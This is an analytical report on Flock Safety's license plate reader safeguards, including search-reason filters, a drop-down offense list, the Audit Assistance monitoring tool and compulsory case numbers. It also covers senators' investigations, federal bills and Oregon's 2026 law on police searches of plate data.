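| Case number requirement | Summer 2025, as an option | Optional until the year-end deadline |
| Drop-down reasons | December 2025 | In force for every search |
| Audit Assistance | April 2026, as an option | Optional until the year-end deadline |
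| Offense filtering | August 2026 | Probably available, since Langley wrote that cities could "now" use it |
| Lockouts | Announced August 2026 | Apparently not yet in use |

### The search-term filter

An Illinois law that took effect in 2024 bars police in other states from searching Illinois plate data for immigration enforcement, abortion cases or gender-affirming care. From January 2024, Flock required outside agencies to attest in the software that they would comply. Flock says some entered forbidden reasons anyway, and in June 2025 it added a filter.

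The filter checks the officer's stated reason for terms connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care. If it finds one, the search excludes every network that has the filter on. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), the filter applies automatically in states with clear laws against these uses, and administrators elsewhere can turn it on. The description does not mention gender-affirming care, although the Illinois law covers it.

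Nobody seems to get an alert when the filter blocks a search. Flock says that it does not "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". If an officer in Texas tries to search an Illinois agency's cameras for a forbidden purpose, neither that agency nor the officer's own chief can therefore learn of it.

The filter let through "hehehe" because it contains no forbidden word. The more serious problem is that the filter also accepted "investigation", which an officer can enter for any search. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon looked into the filter after Flock agreed to apply it to cameras in his state. In a letter to Langley, Wyden (2025) called the filter easy to circumvent and wrote that Flock had confirmed it did not forbid generic reasons. In EFF's data on 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, more than 14%, or about 1.6 million, had only the word "investigation" and no case number.

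Flock claimed in June 2025 that the filter significantly reduced the risk of misuse, "whether intentional or inadvertent". This is believable for inadvertent misuse, because an officer in another state who has never heard of the Illinois law and honestly types "ICE detainer" won't get Illinois data. But an officer who knows the law can get around the filter by typing a different word. Officers may also learn from the filter which words to avoid, and then a city that searches its log for "ICE", as Berkeley did, will find fewer immigration-related searches.

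Flock has also limited searches by federal agencies. In October 2025 Thomas wrote that they could no longer use the statewide or national lookup tools, and that Flock would label their requests for access as federal. But one of the log rows that van Pelt published, from November 17, 2025, has that label and records a lookup by the US Postal Inspection Service across 3,241 networks. Either thousands of agencies had agreed to share with it directly, or the limit wasn't working.

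Such limits don't help when local police lend federal agents their passwords. Since the beginning of August 2026, everyone who logs in to Flock has needed a second proof of identity as well as a password. That makes lending an account harder, though an officer could still pass on a code.

### The optional case number

In June 2025, Flock said that starting in August, agencies would be able to require case numbers for searches. Langley now says the option was introduced in July 2025, as does The Philadelphia Inquirer. An agency that turned it on could require case numbers only from its own officers, so officers elsewhere could still search its cameras without one.

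According to Wyden, the setting that let an agency require case numbers also exempted its officers from giving any reason when they searched other agencies' cameras. Flock told his staff that it had removed the option on August 18, 2025, shortly after they asked about it. Wyden's wording leaves it unclear whether Flock temporarily removed the whole setting or only the exemption, but agencies were using the case number requirement in 2026.

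The exemption helps explain the blank reasons in EFF's records, and it contradicts Langley's June 2025 statement that a reason was required every time. If the setting was only weeks old, the exemption can't explain blanks from 2023 or 2024, but the underlying rule may have been older. In slides prepared for New Mexico legislators in July 2025, Flock Safety described every search as requiring "a search reason or case number". Under that rule, officers who gave a case number could leave the reason blank.

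### The drop-down list

In mid-2025, an agency could give its officers a drop-down menu of search reasons, but the default was a text box that accepted anything. Thomas announced on October 30, 2025, that Flock would introduce a compulsory list in November. Flock introduced it in the second week of December.

The categories are based on the National Incident-Based Reporting System, the FBI's scheme for classifying crimes. Police also use the cameras for non-criminal matters, such as finding missing people, and Flock says it expanded the list in response to customer feedback and its own data analysis.

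An officer must pick at least one offense from a menu before running any search, whether of the agency's own cameras or nationwide. The officer can pick several, and can type the first letters of an offense to find it faster. The software checks only that the officer has chosen something. The old text box remains, but officers have to fill it in only if they choose "Other" or their agency requires it, so TechSpot's report that the menu replaced the box is slightly overstated.

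Administrators can also shorten the list, except where the law requires all the categories. That could be useful for a department that has no reason to search for certain offenses. But an officer who can't find the true purpose on the list might pick a wrong category instead of "Other", which would make the log less accurate even though it looked more orderly.

The list has advantages. Officers can no longer run a search with only a blank or a joke such as "LOL" as the reason, because they must also choose an offense. Analysts no longer have to guess that "drigs" means drugs or that "omg" means a motorcycle gang. *Dropdown Reasons*, a tool on van Pelt's site Have I Been Flocked, groups the choices into categories such as violent, property and traffic offenses and shows which agencies use each one. The tool is the best demonstration of the list's usefulness, even though van Pelt is one of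 Flock's harshest critics. The site notes, however, that the audit logs don't report the choices separately.

The list also pushes officers to name an offense that a supervisor can check. With standard categories, software could easily count the different offenses entered for each plate, and so detect a pattern like the one in the case of Christopher Goodson, the Florida officer accused of tracking his estranged wife.

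Critics answer that the list mostly makes lying easier. The ACLU says that it "just offered police a list of acceptable purposes", accurate or not, and van Pelt similarly criticizes the "pre-approved reasons". They are right that the software can't detect a false choice. But officers could already lie easily, and the Milwaukee officer needed only the word "investigation". The list probably matters more to careless officers, who can now click the first plausible offense instead of typing nonsense, which makes their searches harder to spot but no better justified than before.

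TechSpot's account of EFF's analysis reports that many officers pick "Other", but gives no number. This is less evasive than it sounds, because "Other" is the only choice for which Flock always requires an explanation. "Other" with "missing 82-year-old, silver Buick" would be more informative than "theft" alone, though "Other" with "inv" would be no better than an entry on the old form. Readers would therefore learn little from a count of "Other" searches unless it included what the officers typed.

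The list has a greater drawback for the public, because free text sometimes showed the purpose of a search, as in the Texas abortion case. The school police in Buford, Georgia, who were checking where families lived, could truthfully have chosen "fraud" from the list and left the text box empty. Nobody outside the department would then have known that the fraud was about school enrollment.

Flock replies that officers can still add detail and agencies can still require it, as Thomas pointed out when Flock introduced the list. An agency that requires both a category and a written explanation can count searches by category and read officers' explanations for them. Flock could have made this the default, but it made the written explanation optional the same week it removed license plates and officers' names from network audits.

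### Audit Assistance

The filter and the list apply to what officers enter, and an officer can make up a reason. Audit Assistance monitors how officers search, which is more promising because an officer can't follow someone's car without searching for it.

In June 2025, Flock promised that by the end of the year it would release an AI tool to spot suspicious searches and notify administrators in real time, sparing small departments the work of reading logs. The tool launched in April 2026. According to *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), a company press release reprinted in Police Magazine, it continuously monitors searches and shows patterns "that fall outside an agency's typical usage" to the agency's administrators or command staff, who decide what to do. Flock charges nothing extra for the tool.

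Flock won't disclose the criteria, but it has given examples. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions repeated searches for a single plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Techlicious adds an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Goodson's alleged 280 searches in a month would presumably stand out as repeated searches for a single plate.

Comparing searches with an agency's usual behavior can miss bad searches that are common there. If most officers in a department type "inv" and leave out the case number, another such search would not stand out. The problem could be worse in a very small department, where one heavy user may account for much of the usual activity. Flock has not explained whether it also compares officers with those at other agencies, which would help in both cases.

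The tool is also likely to flag some legitimate police work. A detective looking for a kidnapped child might search for one plate dozens of times between midnight and dawn, which matches two of the published examples. This does little harm if an administrator recognizes the case and closes the alert, but frequent false alarms make it more tempting to close alerts without looking. An officer who checks an ex-partner's car once a month, during a normal shift, may never trigger an alert.

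It is reasonable for Flock to keep the exact thresholds secret, because some officers would stop at nineteen searches for a plate if they knew the tool flagged the twentieth. But Flock could share the thresholds with an outside evaluator who agreed to keep them confidential. No independent test of the tool appears to have been published, and the ACLU said in August that nobody had independently evaluated its effectiveness. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, which studies how to regulate police, recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" and advised departments not to replace human audits with the tool until there was evidence that it worked.

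The available evidence comes from Flock and its customers. The launch announcement included praise from police in Fairfax County, Virginia, who had tested the tool, and from Dunwoody, Georgia. Later arrests and firings, such as those in Savannah, are stronger evidence. Flock also hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products in 2026, but Langley presented that as a check on data security. Keeping outsiders out of the system doesn't stop people with valid logins from misusing it, for example to track an ex-girlfriend.

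Langley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power". The logs supplied much of the proof, but in most of the stalking cases the Institute for Justice reviewed, they confirmed a suspicion that a victim had already raised.

Flock Safety has argued that bad officers are just as likely to behave badly without the technology and less likely to be caught. The point about being caught is fair, because following somebody in a patrol car leaves no list of searches. But the claim that they are just as likely to behave badly is doubtful, because without the cameras Goodson could hardly have checked on one car nine times a day for a month while also doing his job.

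### The August 2026 package

In August, more than 4,000 of Flock's 7,000 police customers still had not turned on Audit Assistance. Langley said the company had expected state and local lawmakers to require the optional safeguards. "And they haven't," he told the Inquirer. Isaacs welcomed the case number rule but asked why it had taken so long, saying Flock had no reason not to design the system that way from the start.

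Making the tool compulsory sends alerts to every agency's administrators, but someone still has to act on them. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* concludes that many of the new features depend on customers' own enforcement. Flock's announcement describes no consequence for an agency that ignores its alerts.

The planned lockouts would partly solve the problem of ignored alerts. When a user's searches met Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior, the software would suspend the account until an administrator reviewed it. If the administrator ignored the alert, the officer would be unable to search and would have a reason to complain. Flock says the aim is to stop misuse before it becomes "recurring or widespread". Lockouts would also make false alarms much more disruptive. The detective in the kidnapping case, for example, could lose access at three in the morning. Flock has described an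 emergency bypass for case numbers but not for lockouts.

In some towns the administrator is the police chief. The Philadelphia Inquirer spoke to Marci Bakely, a Georgia woman whose ex-boyfriend, a chief, searched for her plate hundreds of times and faces charges of stalking and misusing a plate reader. Any alert about his account might have gone to him. Langley hoped that mayors and city managers would now press for regular audits or outside supervision. Sending alerts about an administrator to someone else, such as the city manager, would be simpler, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Flock will do this.

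The package also includes offense filtering, which lets camera owners choose the offenses for which other agencies may search their cameras. A city could allow searches for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime but refuse those for immigration enforcement. This is somewhat better than the older search-term filter, though the ACLU dismisses it as a repeat. The older filter allows every search unless it detects a forbidden term, while offense filtering allows only offenses the owner has permitted, so neither "hehehe" nor "investigation" would be enough. An officer can still get in by falsely picking "stolen vehicle", and EFF predicts in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) that the feature will be easy to bypass for that kind of reason.

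Officers can select several offenses for one search, and in Flock's announcement Langley doesn't explain what happens if the city permits one and forbids another. A city would presumably also have to decide whether to allow "Other". Allowing it would let officers type almost any reason, but forbidding it could block an urgent search that fits no category.

The shorter default retention period comes with a feature called Evidence Mode, which keeps selected records beyond the usual deadline for an active investigation. EFF considers the seven-day default the most important of the changes. Langley justified it by writing that police run more than 90% of searches "without a full plate" within a week. The ACLU quotes a different Flock statement, that roughly 90% of all searches happen within a week. Langley's figure excludes searches for complete plates, which are the kind the officers accused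 of stalking ran. A seven-day limit would have stopped them from looking back over a month, but not from checking the same car every day.

It is also unclear how much data Evidence Mode will keep. Langley describes detectives preserving specific data. In the broader statement that the ACLU quotes, "that data is preserved" when a search is tied to a case number. Once every search needs a case number, Evidence Mode could keep the results of every search. The ACLU thinks the change may be good if police keep only what they judge to be evidence, but warns that a broad version would make the retention problem worse.

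### What a compulsory case number can check

Under the rule due by the end of 2026, users will have to enter a case code before running a search. Agencies can bypass this in an emergency, but Flock will flag each such search for an administrator to review. The ACLU found the rule the oddest part of the announcement because Flock had not explained how making an ineffective voluntary measure mandatory would improve it. Langley responds that results at agencies that tried it "have been promising", but gives no figures.

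The rule's usefulness depends on what the software checks. It could check that the box is filled in, that the number belongs to a real case, or that the car is connected to that case. The table shows the result of each check for four possible entries.

| What the officer enters | Is the box filled? | Is the case real? | Does the car belong to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No case given | No case given |
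| An invented number | Yes | No | No |
| A number from an unrelated case | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Flock has described only the first check, which would stop the empty entry and accept the other three. Rankin and Lauer write that officers will have to enter a code "from their records management system", the database where a department keeps its cases. This describes where officers should get the code, not a lookup by Flock. Neither Langley's post nor the press accounts mention a connection between the two systems.

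Many departments should be able to check that a case exists. Flock's software could send the case number to the department's records system and get back a yes or no, without seeing the file. Setting this up would take work because departments number their cases differently and use different software, but the check would catch invented numbers and typing errors.

The check on the car matters most for stalking, but software can do only part of it. If the plate is already in the case file, a program could find the match and clear the search. Often the plate won't be there, because the officer is searching to find out which car was involved. A witness to a burglary may remember only a green sedan, for example, and none of the plates the officer then looks up will be in the file at first. A program could still clear the searches that match, leaving the supervisor far fewer to read.

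Audit Assistance may indirectly catch some false case numbers, if Techlicious is right that it flags one plate searched under several case numbers. It would then flag an officer who invented a new number for each search of the same car, but it might miss one who reused the same false number, since an honest investigation can also produce many searches for one car under one number.

The emergency bypass has a similar flaw. An officer who has a real emergency but no number yet will use it and face a review. An officer with something to hide would do better to type a false number, because the software accepts it without flagging the search. Flock could reduce the problem by also sending administrators a random selection of ordinary searches.

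The rule would still be an improvement. At departments such as Fall River's, where most searches had no case number, supervisors would at least have a number to look up. An invented number is also harder to explain away than an empty box, which an officer may simply have forgotten to fill in. These benefits depend on someone checking the case file. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told Security Management that supervisors should check officers' justifications against case records at random times. He said they should look especially at searches with no case, officers' searches for themselves, and searches for plates that belong to family members or former partners.

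Langley now says that groups such as EFF and the ACLU were right and that police should have to give a case number, according to remarks to the BBC that EFF quotes. EFF replied that it had long held that police need at least a warrant to search past sightings of a particular vehicle. It also asked what would stop Flock from undoing the changes. Flock made these rules by changing its own product, so it can reverse them unless a law or a contract requires them.

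## Why senators judged the safeguards inadequate

Senators from both parties had criticized Flock's safeguards before EFF published the joke entries. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told the company in October 2025 that abuse of its cameras was inevitable. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on August 26, 2026, nineteen days before EFF's report. Both senators had noticed that an officer could justify a search by typing "investigation".

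### Wyden's letter of October 2025

In July 2025 Wyden was still working with Flock and announced that the company had agreed to apply its search-term filter to Oregon's cameras. Less than three months later, he wrote to Langley that Flock was "unable and uninterested" in preventing abuse and recommended that communities remove the cameras.

Wyden concluded that a city could do little about generic reasons getting past the filter, because it couldn't control what outside officers typed when they searched its cameras. He also thought the searches that openly cited immigration or abortion were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", since most officers making such searches would presumably not say so.

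He accused Flock of a "see-no-evil approach" because it did not proactively check its customers' searches. He quoted the company's chief communications officer, who had told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police."

Wyden also questioned whether agencies had freely chosen to share their data. Flock lets an agency use National Lookup only if it opens its own cameras to the other members, which probably helps explain why 75% of police customers had joined. Flock had also assured customers that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no access, although two DHS agencies had run a total of about 375 searches in a trial that year. Flock told Wyden's office that it had misinformed customers because of "internal miscommunication". The number of searches is small, but customers had relied on a false assurance when deciding whether to share.

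In a later letter to the Federal Trade Commission, Wyden added that hackers or foreign spies who got into one customer's account could misuse the nationwide tool. Rules about search reasons would not stop them, because they could type whatever the form required.

Wyden's charge that abuse was "inevitable" is weak if taken literally, since some people across thousands of police agencies will abuse any database. His more serious charge was that Flock took no responsibility for detecting abuse. That was largely fair in October 2025, but six months later the company launched Audit Assistance.

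### Hawley's investigation

Hawley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026) reproduces his letter to Langley, which gave Flock until September 8 to produce documents. According to Solender (2026), in *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras*, he asked for:

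- a list of "any known or suspected misuse of Flock systems" since 2021;
- policies on police access, camera placement and data handling;
- files on the cameras' accuracy and security, and on any data they collect besides license plates;
- contracts with local governments, and details of Flock's investors and sources of revenue.

The letter was only a request. Solender notes that Hawley could seek a subpoena if Flock refused, but he would need the subcommittee's Democratic leadership to agree.

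Hawley cited two examples of misuse: the St. Charles County employee, and the Milwaukee officer whom Flock's audit systems had missed. But the officer's searches came almost a year before Audit Assistance existed, so they are weak evidence about the current tool. An audit did catch the St. Charles County employee, which supports Flock's case at least as much as Hawley's.

Much of the letter concerned errors and commercial use, which better search reasons would not address. Hawley wrote that one California police department had found that 71% of its alerts were wrong, and that Los Angeles police had stopped 161 vehicles in two months because the system wrongly flagged them as stolen. He also worried that Flock's $8.3 billion valuation would push it to find new ways to make money from the data.

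In early September, Sen. Josh Hawley wrote to three of Flock's competitors, Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon Enterprise. *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026), published by his office, gives September 16 as their deadline. In the Axon letter, Hawley (2026) complained of a "woeful lack of safeguards in these systems", but the misuse and errors he described to the competitors all involved Flock. Those cases gave him a good reason to question the competitors but did not show that they had the same problems.

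There is still a case for including other companies' plate readers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) cites a crowdsourced map of more than 137,000 plate readers, over 80% of them Flock's. Rules that apply only to Flock could leave out as many as 27,000 of the mapped cameras.

### Letters from other senators

Wyden wrote to Langley again in mid-September 2026, this time with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. They asked what Flock was doing to "prevent system misuse of any kind", according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026). *Sen. Wyden presses Flock CEO over allegations of surveillance platform abuse* (Porter, 2026) describes their focus as unauthorized surveillance, including searches related to reproductive health care and immigration. The letter became public within days of EFF's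 report, but Wyden had been concerned about those subjects for over a year.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to the Justice Department the following week. They asked for safeguards against "unauthorized access and abuse" and wanted oversight to accompany federal funding for plate readers. Their approach was milder than Wyden's because they assumed that police would keep the cameras.

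### The hearing of September 23

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing nine days after EFF's report. He had invited the heads of Flock and the three competitors the week before, but none came. Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Langley declined. Verkada said that its chief executive could not attend, that it had no national network, and that customers could search only their own systems.

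The witnesses named in press accounts were mostly critics of the cameras. Even the police witness, Sheriff Ross Teeple of Pinal County, Arizona, had ended his contract with Flock. According to Figueroa (2026), in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*, Teeple said the company had told him its images were too poor to identify people, but that he could recognize people in them himself. Langley was absent, so senators could not hear from the person best placed to explain why the safeguards had been optional for so long.

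Neither Roll Call nor Figueroa reports any senator mentioning "LMAO", "idk" or the other entries EFF had published. Senators talked more about the scale of the surveillance, the lack of a warrant and how the data could be used.

| Senator | On search reasons | On audits | On warrants or legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden (Democrat), 2025 letter | Generic reasons defeat the filter, and agencies can't trust one another's reasons | Flock does not proactively audit customers | Recommended removing the cameras |
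| Hawley (Republican), letters, op-ed and hearing | The Milwaukee officer entered "investigation" each time | Companies rely on customers to police themselves | Congress should write protections into law |
| Durbin (Democrat), hearing | No comment reported | No comment reported | Congress should lead in balancing privacy and security |
| Booker (Democrat), hearing | No comment reported | No comment reported | Asked whether states with strict abortion laws could use the cameras to track women |
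| Britt (Republican), letter and hearing | No comment reported | Wanted oversight of federally funded systems | Described both rescues and abuse in Alabama |

Robles (2026) reports Hawley's criticism of self-policing in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*. Figueroa writes that senators thought Fourth Amendment violations were likely because police could track people's movements without a warrant, but quotes none of them endorsing a warrant requirement. Hawley did complain that the system logged people "without any reasonable suspicion", but that is a lower standard than police need for a warrant, and he was talking about collecting the data, not searching it.

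Booker's question prompted Hawley to ask how easily someone could compile a list of people who attended gun shows. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that people seeking abortions and gun owners faced the same threat from mass surveillance. The exchange helps explain why the issue crossed party lines, since each party could picture its opponents using the cameras against its own voters.

*Senate hearing targets Flock Safety as officers face misuse charges* (DiRienzo, 2026) describes emotional testimony about Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail after a Flock camera photographed her Dodge Durango about three miles from a crash that killed three people. Her car was black, but a witness had described the car in the crash as maroon. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

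Isaacs's case is a poor test of the reason field. Police had a real crime to investigate and could have entered an accurate reason and a genuine case number. A judge might well have approved a search for Durangos near the crash. Investigators drew the wrong conclusion from the result, so her testimony supports stricter rules on evidence more than on searching.

### Flock's written reply

Flock's chief legal officer answered Hawley in a letter describing the drop-down list, the coming case number rule and other controls. TechSpot, relying on The Wall Street Journal, reported on the letter the day after the hearing and said in a subheading that the changes followed the hearing. That overstates the Senate's influence, because officers had been using the list since December 2025 and Flock had announced the case number rule two weeks before Hawley opened his inquiry.

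Hawley asked Flock for a list of known or suspected cases of misuse. Flock replied that it kept no single count of confirmed misuse, which did not answer his request. Flock could still have listed the cases it knew about, since it said in the same letter that its monitoring tool had identified several.

The reply did not satisfy Hawley. He told The Wall Street Journal that without limits from companies or the government there would be "a huge problem with the invasion of basic rights and liberties."

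### A network that Congress never authorized

Hawley mainly argued that Congress "never authorized the network", which left Flock's internal policies as "in practice, the only safeguards" for most Americans. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, an op-ed for The Daily Wire, Hawley (2026) compared the situation to the writs of assistance, which let British customs officers in colonial America search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. He wrote that James Otis, the Boston lawyer who challenged the writs in 1761, objected to open-ended authority without limiting rules, not to searches as such.

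The comparison fits the typed reason fairly well, because a Flock user has to state a purpose but nobody outside the police has to find it convincing before the search runs. It fits less well in other respects, because an officer who looks up a plate does not enter anybody's home, and somebody can check the log later.

The lack of congressional authorization is a weak argument by itself, because local governments don't need permission from Congress to buy cameras and companies don't need it to sell them. Hawley's stronger argument is that a local tool became a national database before Congress had written any rules for it. The Congressional Research Service agrees that no specific federal framework governs police use of plate readers, only general laws on investigations and state rules that vary.

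California and Illinois restrict sharing, and prosecutors have charged officers under existing state laws, so "the only safeguards" is an exaggeration. But those laws work only if somebody notices the improper search, which usually depends on Flock's records. When Flock removed plates and officers' names from network audits in December 2025, without a vote by any legislature, it made abuse by outsiders harder for every camera owner to spot. That change is better evidence for Hawley's argument than the two misuse cases in his letter.

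Hawley wrote that he didn't know whether Flock had broken the law and that the Fourth Amendment questions were unsettled. He wanted protections that would apply to every company and outlast Flock's current chief executive, and Flock could not provide those even by agreeing to every demand in his letter.

### The case for the existing system

Flock says that over the past year its cameras aided about a million police investigations and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said the company looked forward to explaining its safeguards to the subcommittee. Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, writes that the cameras helped "close" roughly a million investigations. This is a much stronger claim than Solender's "aided", because a camera can aid an investigation by providing one sighting that leads nowhere.

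Even critics such as Hawley accept that the cameras are useful. *‘Don’t Flock me’* (Sabalow, 2026) credits plate readers in California with helping catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers in the past year. Assessing stricter safeguards requires knowing how many of these cases police would have failed to solve under them. Flock's total doesn't show this, because many of the same searches could have gone ahead with a warrant or under an emergency exception.

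Supporters also point to local control. FBI Director Kash Patel told the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-September that local jurisdictions put up the cameras, and that the FBI gets information case by case and does not have continuous access. He said drivers had "no reasonable expectation of privacy" in what the cameras recorded. He gave examples including the investigation of a shooting at Brown University.

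Cities can decide whether to keep the system. Tempe, Arizona, turned off its cameras on the day Hawley opened his investigation, although the city's monthly audits had found no misuse and its police had found the cameras helpful. Mayor Corey Woods said "the risk of misuse is too great." Flock replied that cases would take longer to solve without the cameras. Both could be right, and a city council can reasonably weigh the risk of misuse against slower investigations.

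Local control weakens once a city shares its data. Cave Creek, a town near Phoenix, dropped Flock partly because officials could not guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies had their data. The ACLU of Maine says Flock's promise of local control gives "a false sense of security" until the company shows it can prevent improper searches. Residents also cannot vote in other towns whose cameras photograph them.

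Flock's remaining defense is that its logs expose misuse, and in many cases the logs have provided strong evidence. But outsiders were often the ones who searched them. *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026) quotes Ky Fireside, an Oregon organizer who worked on the law, as saying that the public had found every misuse Fireside's group knew of, through records requests and transparency portals. This supports keeping detailed logs and suggests that outsiders need to see them.

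Flock doesn't oppose all legislation. Semafor's *Politicians criticize Flock cameras ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the company has called for tighter state guidelines. When Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused it of endangering Fourth Amendment rights, Langley replied, "We believe in the constitution at Flock." The main disagreement is over whether the law should require a warrant.

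### What a warrant would add

No judge should issue a warrant when the only reason given is "LMAO", "idk" or "investigation". To get a warrant, an officer tracking an estranged wife could invent a theft, but would also have to invent details and swear to them before a judge, which is much riskier than choosing "theft" from a menu.

Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice told the subcommittee that a warrant requirement was "the bare minimum". The group's model bill would require a warrant for historical location data in most cases. It would also limit the sharing and retention of data and the use of current sightings. Whitney said none of this would stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car.

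Whitney is largely right about stolen cars, provided that police can still put a plate on a watch list without a warrant and get an alert when the car next passes a camera. A missing child is a harder case, because the most useful sighting may be from twenty minutes earlier. Police would need an emergency exception, and some officers would abuse it. The officer in Menasha had already used a likely excuse when he labeled searches for his girlfriend "welfare". A law could make that excuse harder to use repeatedly by requiring a judge to review each emergency search soon afterward.

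A warrant is difficult to get early in an investigation, when police may have good evidence of a crime but know only the color and type of the car. Judges would have to decide how wide an area and how long a period the search could cover. This might be a useful limit, since a search for every green sedan in a county mostly finds innocent people, but police would lose some leads.

The most practical objection to requiring warrants is the number of searches. EFF's six-month dataset contains 11.4 million nationwide searches, or roughly 63,000 a day. If one warrant covered ten searches, judges would review about 6,300 applications a day. That is fewer than two a day for each of the roughly 3,900 agencies in EFF's 2025 collection, although a busy department such as Fall River's might need four. The burden would depend on how many searches police dropped once they had to justify them, since they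 run some searches now only because searching is so easy.

Judges can also approve weak applications. In the Texas abortion case, the sheriff's office had an open death investigation and might have persuaded a judge, or called the search an emergency. But to persuade a judge, an officer would have had to explain under oath, before searching 83,000 cameras, what crime the woman's movements could help prove. Her partner's alleged assault might have been a valid answer, but only if deputies knew about it at the time.

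### Remedies short of a warrant

A warrant is the only common proposal that requires an independent check before the search. In June 2025, EFF objected that Flock's planned alerts might flag a search only after the harm had occurred. Most of the alternatives to a warrant have the same weakness, but they cost less and can cover searches that a warrant rule exempts.

| Remedy | What it adds to a typed reason | Effect on "LMAO" | Effect on a false "theft" |
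|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge reviews sworn facts before the search | Stops the search unless the officer gives a real justification | Forces the officer to lie under oath, in detail |
| Legal list of purposes | A binding rule to compare the reason with | Makes the entry a violation, even if the software accepts it | None, unless somebody investigates |
| Independent audit | An outsider compares the search with the case file | Finds out the real purpose, if the file or officer can supply it | Can expose the lie, if the audit includes that search |
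| Penalties | A cost for misuse | Probably small if the search was legitimate | Deters officers who think they might get caught |
| Limits on sharing and retention | No check on the reason | Fewer sightings for the officer to see | Fewer sightings for the officer to see |

Audits and penalties depend on each other, because officers are little deterred unless they expect to be both caught and punished. Limiting the data officers can search is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a lie. Whatever the officer's motive, a search with a joke entered as the reason does less damage if it covers 60 local cameras instead of 83,000. A short retention period helps less against an officer who checks the same car every day.

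Benn Jordan, who publicizes the cameras' security problems on YouTube, asked the subcommittee to require independent security tests of companies like Flock. Such tests would help keep out hackers but do little about officers' own searches.

### Federal bills

The House has at least four bills on the subject, all either bipartisan or sponsored by Republicans. Most would only indirectly affect the reasons local police give for searches.

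| Sponsor | Main proposal | What it would mean for a local officer's search |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Burchett, Republican, Tennessee | Bar federal agencies from buying or operating systems that track people | Little direct effect |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat, Illinois | Tie some transportation funds to state bans on plate readers, except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people | In states that complied, police could not search over a robbery |
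| Thomas Massie, Republican, Kentucky | Bar federal funds for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security | Departments could continue with their own money |
| Keith Self, Republican, Texas | Restrict federal funds and require a warrant for federal use of local Flock data, except in emergencies | No warrant needed for the local officer's own case |

Self summed up his argument as "Get a warrant", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). His proposal would matter most where federal agents now rely on local police for data. It would not have required a warrant for Goodson's alleged searches in Florida or the "LMAO" search in Indiana, because local officers ran those searches.

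The Congressional Research Service says H.R. 8470 would require law enforcement to get a warrant to search certain data held by third parties, and that the bill's exceptions do not include plate reader data. If the bill covers local police as well as federal agents, as that description suggests, it would do the most to replace the reason police type in with a judge's decision.

H.R. 9800 would bar federal agencies from using systems such as Flock's and would keep data obtained in violation of that ban out of court. Excluding the data could deter an agent who wants a conviction, but not one who is following an ex-partner and doesn't intend to go to court.

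Senators have proposed little legislation to match their criticism. The only Senate bill the Congressional Research Service named, S. 3997, would require reports on data collection at border checkpoints. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, promised on August 26 to introduce a bill to stop what he called AI mass surveillance.

All the numbered bills were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them on September 3. Any that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce them again.

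Congress has limited power to direct local police, so several proposals rely on funding. Whitney suggested making federal police grants conditional on states and cities adopting restrictions like those in the model bill. A department that needs no federal money could ignore such a condition, so a rule that applied directly to companies selling access across state lines might cover more departments.

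### Oregon's law and failures elsewhere

Oregon already requires an officer who searches plate data for a criminal investigation to log the purpose and the specific type of crime. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 1516, which took effect when Governor Tina Kotek signed it on March 31, 2026. Entries such as "LMAO" or "investigation" would not meet the requirement, but a false entry of "theft" would appear to.

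The law also requires vendors to give police agencies monthly and quarterly audits, which the public can see once identifying details are removed. The audits must cover the purposes of searches and any agencies for which police ran them. They are not independent, since the vendor produces them, and they cannot show whether the stated purposes were true. But the public will get regular reports without having to fight for each one.

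Oregon agencies can keep the data for only 30 days unless it is connected to a criminal investigation or court case. Police from other states can get information relevant to a law enforcement purpose, but they can't have unrestricted or continuing access. When an agency shares data, it must log who asked and how many cameras the search covered.

The law lets members of the public sue vendors that share data intentionally or through gross negligence. Fireside doubts that many people could find a lawyer to take such a case. Nanguneri describes the right to sue as covering only vendors, so someone whose ex-partner misused a police login would need another legal route. Flock praised the law for setting rules while keeping the cameras useful, which makes it harder for the company to argue that mandatory records would severely hamper police work.

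Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on license plate readers in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them, according to News From The States' *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws* (2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2025. Abridged's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) reports five failed attempts there since 2022, including one in 2026.
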